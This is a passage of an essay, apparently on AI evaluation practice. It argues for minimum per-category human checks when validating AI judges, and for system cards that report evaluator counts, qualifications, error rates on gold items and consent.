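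A representative sample can also include too few outputs from a rare category to show how accurate the AI judge is on it. If 2% of a model's outputs are in a particular dialect, a representative sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the AI judge and a fluent evaluator agreed on all six, the judge could be wrong about a large share of the outputs in that dialect. Companies should set a minimum number of human checks for each category, as well as for the whole test.

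Companies should also publish enough for readers to see where the panel was weak. For each category, a system card (the document in which a company describes a model's tests) could give the number of evaluators, how they qualified, their detection and false-flag rates on gold items, and the share of outputs they skipped. Aroyo and colleagues did part of this by publishing their evaluators' age, gender and race along with every individual verdict and a set of expert labels, so other researchers can calculate how often any group disagreed with the experts. If a category has only one evaluator, the published error rate is that person's own, so the company should get their consent first.
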